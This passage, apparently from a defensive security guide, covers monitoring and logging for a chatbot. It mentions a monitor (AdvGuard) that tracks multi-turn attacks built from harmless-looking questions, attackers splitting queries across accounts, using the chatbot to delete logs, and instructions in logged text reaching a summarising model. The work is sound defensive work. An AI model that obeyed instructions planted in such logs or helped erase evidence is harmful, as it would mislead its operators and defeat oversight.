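The order of messages matters because some attacks consist of questions that look harmless one at a time. AdvGuard, the monitor by Nayan and colleagues, therefore relies on the application to assign every query to the right session and keep the queries in order. To catch attackers who split their questions across accounts, the owner could search the logs of all accounts for similar messages or repeated requests for the same record.

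The chatbot's database role must not be able to change or delete the logs, or an attacker could use the chatbot to remove the evidence. The logs will also contain private questions and profile data, so the owner has to limit who can read them and how long he keeps them. Because the logs include the attacker's text, a log viewer that displays it as HTML could run the attacker's script in an administrator's browser, and a model that summarises the logs would receive any instructions in that text as input.
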